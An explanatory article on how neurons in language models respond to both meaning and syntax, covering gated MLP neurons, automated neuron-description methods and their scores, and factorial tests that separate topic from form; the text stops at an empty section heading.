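# Neurons in language models that respond to both meaning and syntax: how to interpret them and what ablating them shows

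## What a neuron in a language model is, and how it can respond to both meaning and form

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces one number for each token. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in all, according to the website *Neuron Persona Library*.

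Many neurons in a language model respond both to a subject and to some surface property of the text, such as a punctuation mark or the position of a word in its sentence. Researchers have long hoped to understand these models neuron by neuron, but such mixed responses make neurons hard to name. If a neuron's value rises whenever the text turns to law, for example, the name "law neuron" may describe only part of what it responds to. The mixture also makes it hard to predict what the model will lose if someone switches the neuron off.

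### Inside the MLP block

A transformer keeps a vector for each token in a text, called the residual stream, which is usually a few thousand numbers long. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP block. Some studies use "unit" to mean a neuron, while others use it to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream.

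Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, write out the two common forms of the block. Older designs such as GPT-2, and the Pythia family of research models, have the plain form:

y = W_down GELU(W_up x)

Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B have the gated form:

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

Here x is the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step, and y is what the block adds back to it. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. GELU and SiLU are nonlinear functions applied to each number separately. Noam Shazeer proposed the gated form for transformers in 2020. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models where it has become standard.

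A single neuron of the plain kind has one row of W_up and one column of W_down. Its row, w_up, is a list of weights as long as x. The model multiplies each weight by the matching entry of x and sums the products to get the neuron's pre-activation, w_up · x. The pre-activation is large when x and w_up point in similar directions, near zero when they are nearly perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

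The pre-activation z then goes through the function GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, GELU(3) is 2.996 and GELU(−3) is −0.004. The output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is well away from zero.

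Last, the model multiplies the neuron's column of W_down, called its output vector, by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream. The output vector is fixed after training, so the text affects only how much of it the neuron adds. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model's behavior in some direction.

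The anonymous *Neuron Persona Library* shows how much one such vector can do. It added a large multiple of a single neuron's output vector to the residual stream of Qwen3-8B, asked the model "Who are you?", and repeated this for every neuron, both adding and subtracting the vector. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. When the vector for neuron 271 of layer 7 was added, it claimed to be a smallpox virus. Even the smallest changes were 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, so the replies show what an output vector can do when it is made this large, but they are a poor guide to what the neuron does in ordinary text. The same vector can also have different effects in different places, because later layers combine it with whatever else the residual stream holds.

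### Why a gated neuron has two usable signs

In the plain form, a neuron can add a large multiple of its output vector but can subtract at most about 0.17 times that vector, because GELU never falls below about −0.17.

The gated form removes this limit. A gated neuron has two lists of input weights, w_gate and w_up, and its activation is

SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a function shaped much like GELU. (Some papers call it Swish.) The gate value w_gate · x settles how far the gate is open. The up value w_up · x goes through no nonlinear function at all, so it can be as negative as it can be positive. With an open gate, a negative up value makes the whole activation negative, and the model subtracts the output vector at full strength. The four possible sign combinations, with made-up inputs, come out as follows.

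| Gate value | Up value | SiLU(gate value) | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | adds the output vector strongly |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | subtracts it strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | subtracts it weakly |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | adds it weakly |

Positive and negative activations of a neuron have opposite direct effects on the output. If the neuron's output vector raises the logit of "when", a positive activation adds the vector and makes "when" more likely, while a negative activation subtracts it and makes "when" less likely. The two signs can also occur in quite different kinds of text. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector points away from "when". If the residual stream holds no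 trace of "when" but does hold time-related words, the activation is negative, which promotes "when". If the time-related words are missing too, the activation is positive and suppresses "when" further.

A neuron in the last layer of the same model is harder to interpret. Its output vector closely matches the word "again". For *GLUScope*, a paper on a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the model on about 20 million tokens and sorted this neuron's activations by the signs of its gate and up values. In 67.7 percent of cases the gate value was positive and the up value negative, so the neuron subtracted the "again" vector. The strongest of these activations came before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later", and the researchers' earlier paper notes that they often fall on punctuation marks. They guess that the neuron may be keeping "again" from being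 predicted where a similar adverb belongs. In 17.34 percent of cases both values were negative, which gave a positive product, so the neuron added the vector. The largest of these activations fell where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance on "once". The other two combinations showed no obvious pattern.

Someone who looked only at this neuron's strongest activations would find punctuation and adverbs, and miss the contexts that best explain its output vector. The weak activation behind a nearly closed gate can matter in other neurons too. Kong and colleagues found that models use negative pre-activations (in a gated neuron, negative gate values), above all for grammar.

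Which sign counts as positive is arbitrary, since reversing every weight in both w_up and the output vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, but it matters that there are two. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire therefore counts them separately in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that set off a dispute in late 2026 over how mixed neurons are. The essay calls each sign of a neuron a "pole" and describes poles, rather than whole neurons, as having or lacking one main job.

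### Meaning, form and mixtures of the two

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as the passage being about law or the current token being a semicolon. The residual stream carries many features at once, and a neuron's input weights can overlap with several of them. The arithmetic does not separate features of meaning from features of form, so one neuron can respond to both.

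A neuron's response can show three kinds of selectivity. Concept selectivity is a stronger response to a meaning or subject, whatever words and sentence form express it. For example, a neuron selective for law fires on both "the plaintiff appealed" and "she asked a higher judge to overturn it". Syntactic selectivity is a stronger response to a grammatical structure, word class, punctuation mark or position in the sentence, whatever the subject. A neuron with this selectivity might fire on semicolons in both contracts and recipes. Word-form selectivity is a response to a particular word in any of its meanings. For example, a neuron fires on "court" in reports of both a trial and a tennis match. Word-form selectivity is easy to mistake for concept selectivity because most uses of a word share a meaning.

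Word forms matter on the output side as well. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps to produce the name "John" in answer to two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have no subject in common. The output is the same four letters both times. (This neuron also works in reverse: its activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so the model produces "John" by subtracting the output vector.)

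A neuron can combine meaning and form in at least two ways. A plain neuron adds up the contributions to its pre-activation, so if its weights overlap with both a legal feature and a semicolon feature, either may be enough to make it fire. A gated neuron multiplies two sums, so it can come closer to requiring both features at once. Gerstner and Schütze imagine a neuron whose gate weights match "the next token should be a verb" and whose up weights match the word "review". It would promote "review" strongly only where the grammar calls for a verb and the word is already a candidate. Across the 12 gated models they examined, the gate and up weights were close to perpendicular in most neurons, so most neurons respond to two different directions. The two directions don't always correspond to different concepts, though. In several neurons they examined closely, both directions detected the same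 concept.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several features that seem unrelated. The standard example in language models comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a deliberately tiny transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. A leading explanation of such mixtures is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. To get units that were easier to interpret, the group trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

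Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept, and that responses which seem unrelated may share a regularity nobody has spotted yet. For example, another neuron in Anthropic's small model responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Whether it is polysemantic depends on whether "not English" counts as one concept or each language, such as Russian, counts separately.

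### A constructed neuron for law and semicolons

A real neuron has thousands of weights, so the example below uses an invented neuron, with invented numbers, to make the calculations easier.

This neuron is of the plain kind and has two features in its input. The legal feature ℓ is 1 on legal terms such as "plaintiff" and on semicolons that close a legal clause, to which attention has carried the legal meaning. It is 0 on all other tokens. The semicolon feature s is 1 on semicolons and 0 elsewhere. The neuron's weights overlap more with ℓ than with s, and its pre-activation is 3ℓ + 2s.

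| Token | ℓ | s | Pre-activation | Activation | Occurrences per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 100 |
| Semicolon outside legal text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 40 |
| Semicolon closing a legal clause | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5.00 | 10 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,850 |

For each unit of activation, the output vector raises the logit of "court" by 0.2 and that of "however" by 0.1. Since the vector is fixed, the two always rise together. After a semicolon in a recipe, the neuron raises "however" by about 0.2, which is reasonable, but it also raises "court" by about 0.4, even though "court" is unlikely to come next. Other parts of the model would have to offset the increase in "court".

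Suppose a researcher lists the 50 tokens in such a sample on which this neuron fires most strongly, and finds 40 legal terms and 10 semicolons from legal clauses. The label "law neuron" fits the whole list but is incomplete, because 40 of the 150 tokens on which the neuron fires, more than a quarter, are semicolons that have nothing to do with law. It is less clear whether the neuron is also polysemantic. Statutes and contracts use semicolons to separate the items of long lists, so a real neuron with this profile might be responding to some pattern of legal drafting that covers both legal terms and semicolons.

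A neuron's label matters most when someone acts on it, for example by ablating the neuron. Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or an average, to see what changes. A researcher who sets this neuron to zero, expecting to weaken the model on law, does weaken it there. After a legal term, the logit of "court" drops by 0.6, which cuts its odds against an unaffected token by a factor of about 1.8. But the odds of "however" after a semicolon in a recipe also fall, by a factor of about 1.2, which the researcher could not have predicted from the label.

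The usual overall measure of such damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. Higher perplexity means worse prediction; a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, the same rise could come from lost legal knowledge or from misplaced punctuation.

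## Finding out what a neuron responds to

To label a neuron, a researcher runs the model on a large collection of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, reads a sample of the passages where it fired, writes a description, and tests the description on new text. Shortcuts at any step tend to make the neuron look simpler than it is. They are especially risky with a neuron that responds to both meaning and syntax, because a small or one-sided sample may show only one of the two.

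### Choosing the text and recording both signs

What a neuron seems to mean can depend on the corpus, the collection of text used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues searched each of four corpora for the sentences that most strongly activated single units of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. Unit 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each corpus. On average, a unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

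These units were coordinates of a vector in BERT's last layer, not neurons, so the figure of 2.5 doesn't apply to neurons. But a neuron's strongest examples can mislead in the same way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fired on many unrelated phrases in a sample of 300 million tokens. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were of it firing on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have thought the neuron detected one German word fragment.

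Checking a neuron's description against several kinds of text can reveal responses that a single corpus would miss. In a corpus of recipes, for example, the invented neuron from the previous section would fire only on semicolons, so a researcher would not see that it also responds to law.

With gated neurons, the researcher also has to keep the strongest negative activations. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research lab Transluce, shows a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose most negative activations come in text about places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. Its most positive activations come in text containing "eastern" or "east coast", and in one case a timestamp in US Eastern time. Together, the two sets suggest that the neuron distinguishes the two American coasts, whereas the positive examples alone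 would suggest a neuron for the east. Negative activations matter less in a model without gated neurons, such as GPT-2, where they are always weak, though they still play a part in grammar.

### Sampling the whole range of activation

Most published methods describe a neuron from the few inputs that activate it most strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. They switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every image. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, 0.2 percent of the set, accounted for only 1.5 percent of its total effect on average. The top tenth of the images accounted for 31 percent, and the top half for 77 percent.

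A neuron can also respond weakly to a different concept from the one that activates it most. One neuron in the classifier fired most strongly on snow and skiing, and less strongly on dog-like animals. In language models, a neuron's effect may be distributed differently across its weak and strong activations, but Choi and colleagues report that behaviors they wanted to understand in Llama sometimes depended on activations well below the strongest.

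A simple precaution is to divide all the tokens on which the neuron fires into bands by activation strength and read random passages from each band. For the invented law neuron, the weakest quarter would contain only semicolons outside legal text.

Another check is to average the neuron's activation over every occurrence of each word in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for several neurons that had each seemed to respond to the names of athletes in one sport. Most turned out to fire on all kinds of words about that sport, while the supposed hockey neuron appeared to respond to words about Canada.

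### Writing a description and testing it

A description of a neuron is a prediction about where it will fire, so it has to be precise enough to test, and many descriptions are not. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) quote the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and ask whether it covers question marks. More than 30 percent of the descriptions in the collection they examined contain the phrase "related to", which leaves it unclear which inputs count.

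A description that is too broad predicts that the neuron will fire on passages where it doesn't. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a neuron-like feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't". The description "the word stop" fits every passage that strongly activates the feature, but it is wrong most of the time. To catch such errors, the researcher collects new passages that fit the description and counts how often the neuron doesn't fire. A description can also be too narrow. To check for this, the researcher collects new passages on which the neuron fires and counts how many the description doesn't cover.

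A poor description of a neuron can look excellent if researchers don't count what activates the neuron in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers. On a test set of titles and randomly chosen other tokens, it scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure that accounts for both false positives and misses and has a maximum of 1. But paper titles made up less than half of its activations in ordinary text. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

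The two error rates can also help correct a description. If a neuron fires on every passive verb but also on much else, it may respond to something broader than passive verbs. If it fires only on verbs but misses many, it may respond to a particular kind of verb.

### The first large automatic attempt

Reading passages by hand takes minutes per neuron, and even small models have hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to read passages for the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons.

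The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the passages on which a neuron fired most strongly, with the activation at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. In the next step, called simulation, GPT-4 used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The researchers scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

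A high correlation shows that the description predicts the activations, but not that the errors are harmless to the model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of seminar notes, explain a stricter score that the team used less because it was expensive. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the model's output changes. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation, and compare:

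score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D is the difference between the altered and the normal next-token probabilities, averaged over tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions could replace the neuron perfectly, and 0 means they were no better than its average. The team found that the correlation, which takes less compute, tracked this score reasonably well.

For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, GPT-4's description accounted for more than half of the variance in activation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 or higher. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower for larger models. Descriptions of more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting" when it announced the work.

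A low score can mean that the neuron is mixed, or that GPT-4 missed the pattern or simulated it badly, so the 1.7 percent doesn't measure the share of neurons with one simple job. In this project, GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. The scores also improved when the team asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description based on how the neuron responded to them. OpenAI adds that some neurons might represent a single concept that people have no word for.

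The method also showed only what makes a neuron fire, not what the neuron then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. It might signal to later layers that a capital letter is likely to come next, or it might help count sentences. To study a neuron's effects, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied its output vector by the model's final matrix, which gives its direct effect on the logit of every token. Neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence raised the logits of most capitalized words, including "Finally" and "However", and lowered those of most lowercase words. The lowercase words they raised most included "amazon" and "wordpress", so these neurons probably also help write web addresses, where a period comes before a lowercase name.

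### What the most confident descriptions got wrong

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons, drawn at random from those whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent. For each description, another model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for passages on which the neuron fired, and had the model judge whether the description covered them.

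The neuron fired on 64 percent of the passages that fit its description, and the description fit 50 percent of the passages on which the neuron fired. The average F1 was 0.56, far above the zero for descriptions paired with random neurons, but low for descriptions that were supposed to be nearly perfect. Within this group, GPT-4's own scores did not help distinguish better descriptions from worse ones, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1.

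Some of the failures show how a description can name the right area and the wrong boundary.

| GPT-4's description | The neuron fired on | The neuron stayed silent on |
|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" |
| years, specifically four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" |
| color-related words | "violet", "pink" | "magenta" |
| the word "most" and words related to comparison | "most people" | "the most talented artist" |
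| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | "themselves" | "herself" |

The neuron for "most" might be responding to the word's grammatical role, since "most" states a quantity in "most people" but forms a superlative in "most talented". Establishing that would require testing the neuron on many more sentences.

The score often missed these errors because it was computed on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000 and 2001". The description is wrong only for passages containing "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains that number, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent, so the false description would nearly always get a perfect score.

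Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. They took prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes correctly, and replaced a neuron's activation with the value it has when the year in the prompt is 2000. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran such swaps on groups of neurons, using tasks that involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. They chose the groups by GPT-4's descriptions, at random, or by how well the neurons' activations matched the relevant words. The groups chosen by description did about as well as the random ones, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. The groups chosen by activation did much better than both.

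They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. This is a demanding test, because a model can spread its representation of a year over hundreds of neurons that each respond to years. The descriptions could therefore still be right about when neurons fire, but in 2023 nobody could safely use them to choose which neurons to edit.

### More candidates and more than one description

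Choi and colleagues used the same three steps with a more extensive search. They described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For each sign, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions from slightly different sets of examples, and the researchers kept the one that best allowed a simulator to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. This cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

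One of their examples shows how extra candidate descriptions help distinguish a neuron that responds to meaning from one that responds to form. For the positive activations of neuron 8883 in layer 31, one candidate was "mentions of stability, reliability", along with questions about quality, and it scored 0.08. Another candidate listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responds to a sequence of letters, even in Russian and Italian text. If the researchers had generated only one candidate, they might have ended up with the description about stability.

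On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. The scores were this high partly because the team had trained the simulator on descriptions of this kind. With a simulator that had no such training, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.38 and the expert's averaged 0.34, and both sets left most of the variance unexplained.

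The descriptions still cover mainly the strongest activations, because the method generates them from those alone and scores them on 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones. Choi and colleagues found neurons labeled "bible" that fired on text unrelated to the Bible.

A single description can hardly cover everything a mixed neuron responds to. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each neuron five. PRISM draws 1,000 passages spread evenly over the top 1 percent by average activation, sorts them into five clusters of similar texts, and has a language model describe each cluster. The neuron counts as polysemantic if the descriptions differ and as having one meaning if they are alike. For example, other researchers had labeled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having one meaning, but PRISM found several quite different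 ones.

To test a description, the team had a model write ten new texts that fit it, then compared the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. They scored the comparison with AUROC, the chance that the neuron is more active on a fitting text than on a random one. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
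| Bills and colleagues | 0.64 | not available |
| Choi and colleagues | not available | 0.59 |
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, average of five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best-of-five figures make PRISM look better than it is, since the best of five guesses will usually beat a single guess. On average, its descriptions score no better than the older method's on GPT-2 XL, and close to chance on Llama. So PRISM often finds a good description that a single attempt would miss, but it also produces several poor ones, and someone has to test them to find the good one.

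PRISM has two further drawbacks for neurons that mix meaning and form. It uses only positive activations, which leaves out half of the behavior of a gated neuron. It also clusters whole passages by similarity, which depends largely on their subject. A neuron that fires on semicolons regardless of topic could therefore get five descriptions about five different topics and be mistaken for a polysemantic one.

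### Kinds of neuron and where they sit

Other researchers have searched for particular kinds of neurons rather than trying to describe every one. They have found many with clear roles, and these roles vary with layer depth.

Early layers contain neurons that respond to single words. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. An OPT neuron outputs zero when its pre-activation is negative, so at any token it is either on or off. The researchers called a neuron a token detector if at least 95 percent of its firing was on the same one to five tokens, and if it fired at least 95 percent of the time when those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, all in the first half of the network. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

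For more than 80 percent of the token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. The "school" neuron raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district" but lowers the score of "school" itself, the opposite of what its label suggests. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model is removing the current word to make room for a prediction of the next one.

Early neurons also respond to short phrases, or n-grams, but there are far too many phrases for each to have its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in Pythia that respond to 21 compounds such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many neurons seemed to pick out one compound almost perfectly, but on more text each also fired on a huge variety of other phrases. But by adding the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security", the researchers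 could separate it almost completely from everything else.

Position neurons respond to how far a token is from the start of the text, whatever the text is. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring how well a token's position predicts whether a neuron fires. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons each respond to part of the range, and together they cover all 2,048 positions. Larger models had fewer neurons tied to exact positions. A word's position within its sentence is a matter of syntax and needs a separate test.

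In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons, which fire on nearly all tokens of a certain kind of text, such as French or US patents. One neuron in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in code written in other programming languages. These neurons come close to concept selectivity but don't match the concept exactly. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the neurons for programming code don't fire inside comments.

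Context neurons can also occur in earlier layers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports one in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

Syntax neurons rarely match the categories in a grammar book. In layer 8 of the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on every passive verb, as well as on neighboring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun. A neuron in the next layer fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Each neuron may respond to a single category that the model uses, even if it might look like a mixture to someone working from a fixed list of grammatical categories.

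Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, to see which neurons a model learns reliably. They counted a neuron as universal if it had a close counterpart in the other copies that fired on the same tokens. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons were universal, and most of these had clear interpretations, including neurons for a particular letter, a neuron that fires when the previous token contains a comma, and a neuron for medical text. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training and that more than 80 percent of them remain universal at later stages.

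These surveys were searches for clear cases, so they give little idea of how common such cases are. Researchers first estimated the share of mixed neurons in 2026, and they disagree about it.

In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, some neurons follow structure on most of the text. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, recorded all 3,072 neurons of its MLP block on 512,000 tokens and assigned roles to 27 of them. Seven of these fire on more than 75 percent of tokens, so a list of their strongest activations would say little about them. Balogh instead compared the classes of token on which each fires unusually often and unusually rarely. Six of the seven follow linguistic structure, such as the continuation of a clause or a list. The seventh follows concrete reference: it fires on currencies, dates and names, and less on abstract adjectives. (Balogh counts any activation above 0.1 or below −0.1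 as firing, so some of this firing is the weak negative output that a plain neuron gives when its pre-activation lies between about −1.5 and −0.25.)

The number of these neurons that fire together also indicates whether the block is useful at that point in the text. When none of the seven fires, the block raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average. The benefit shrinks as more of them fire, and when five or more fire, the block slightly lowers the probability, by 0.020 when all seven do. Balogh found no comparable structure in the other eleven layers, and could not interpret the remaining 3,040 or so neurons of the last layer individually.

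## Testing whether a neuron follows the meaning or the form

A well-tested description of a neuron may still not show whether it responds to a subject or to the way people write about that subject. Ordinary text rarely helps, because subject and style vary together. Legal writing is an extreme case. According to MIT News' *Objection*, three researchers compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with newspaper articles, movie scripts, academic papers and other writing. The contracts had more passive verbs, more capitalized words, more rare words such as "lessee", and often long definitions in the middle of sentences. Punctuation also varies by genre, according to an Editing Research (2023) article on a study by Kun Sun and Rong Wang. A neuron that fires throughout contracts but seldom in novels could be responding to any of these properties, and reading more contracts would not show which.

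Language models also learn these associations, so meaning and form can be mixed inside the model as well as in the corpus. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) trained OLMo-2 models further on sentences in which each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, then completed 94 percent of facts correctly when the sentence had the usual sequence for that kind of fact, but 40 percent when it had a sequence from another kind. In the paper's main example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same parts of speech. A neuron in such a model might respond to a sentence pattern because the pattern helps predict the subject matter.

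### Crossing meaning with form

To separate meaning from form, a researcher can vary them independently by choosing two topics and two forms and writing text for all four combinations. For law and semicolons, the set could be legal text with and without semicolons, and text on another topic with and without them.

| | Semicolon | No semicolon |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | The tenant broke the lease; the landlord sued. | The tenant broke the lease, and the landlord sued. |
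| Other | The baker burned the bread; the customer left. | The baker burned the bread, and the customer left. |

Sentences in the same row share a subject and nearly all their words, while sentences in the same column share punctuation and sentence structure. The researcher writes a few hundred such sets with different words, records the neuron's activation at the same place in each sentence (here, the punctuation mark after the first clause), and averages the activations for each combination of row and column.

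The invented law neuron from earlier did not activate at all on most tokens. Real neurons are noisier, so suppose that a more realistic version has these average activations.

| | Semicolon | No semicolon | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Other | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Column average | 2.25 | 1.25 | |

Three numbers describe the pattern:

effect of meaning = 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5

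effect of form = 2.25 − 1.25 = 1.0

interaction = (3.0 − 2.0) − (1.5 − 0.5) = 0

The neuron responds to both law and semicolons. A semicolon adds the same amount, 1.0, whatever the subject, so the interaction is zero and the label "neuron for semicolons in legal text" would be wrong.

The size of each effect depends on which texts the researcher compares. If the researcher had compared contracts with business news instead of text about baking, the effect of meaning might have been much smaller, so it would be risky to conclude that the neuron is "60 percent about law".

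### What an interaction means

A large interaction would mean that the neuron's response to law depends on whether a semicolon is present. The two main effects alone cannot show this. Here are three more invented neurons, all with the same main effects.

| What makes the neuron fire strongly | Legal, semicolon | Legal, none | Other, semicolon | Neither | Effect of meaning | Effect of form | Interaction |
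|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and semicolons add up | 3.0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Only both together | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Either one is enough | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −2.5 |

A neuron that responds only when the meaning and the form are both present might detect a single thing, such as the items in a statute's list. Neuroscientists call a response to a combination "nonlinear mixed selectivity" when it differs from the sum of the responses to the parts. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the example of a "grandmother cell", which responds to one combination of features and to none of them alone.

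An interaction can also come from the activation function. Suppose that law and semicolons each add 2 to a plain neuron's pre-activation, which is otherwise −2. The four pre-activations are then 2, 0, 0 and −2, and their interaction is zero. GELU turns these into activations of about 1.95, 0, 0 and −0.05, which have an interaction of 1.9. The neuron then looks as if it detects the combination, although it only adds the two inputs. Repeating the calculation on the pre-activations, or on the gate and up values separately for a gated neuron, can reveal this.

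Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, found the same effect in trained networks. They invented a language in which each token depended on an item (like the word "walk"), a grammatical class (like "verb"), and the surrounding context. They then split the average hidden vector M for item i in class c into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the item contributes in every class, β(c) is what the class contributes for every item, and γ(i, c) is the interaction specific to a combination of item and class, such as "walk" as a verb. In some versions of the language, item and class had purely additive effects, but small networks with a nonlinear activation function still learned an interaction. Its median size was only 0.56 percent of the representation in the widest networks, but it was statistically distinguishable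 from zero in 45 percent of runs, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Networks without a nonlinear function could not produce an interaction.

The group also found interactions in all six pretrained language models they examined, and the interactions grew in later layers. These measurements concern whole vectors, but they suggest that a small interaction in a neuron needs no special explanation.

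### Separating meaning from word form

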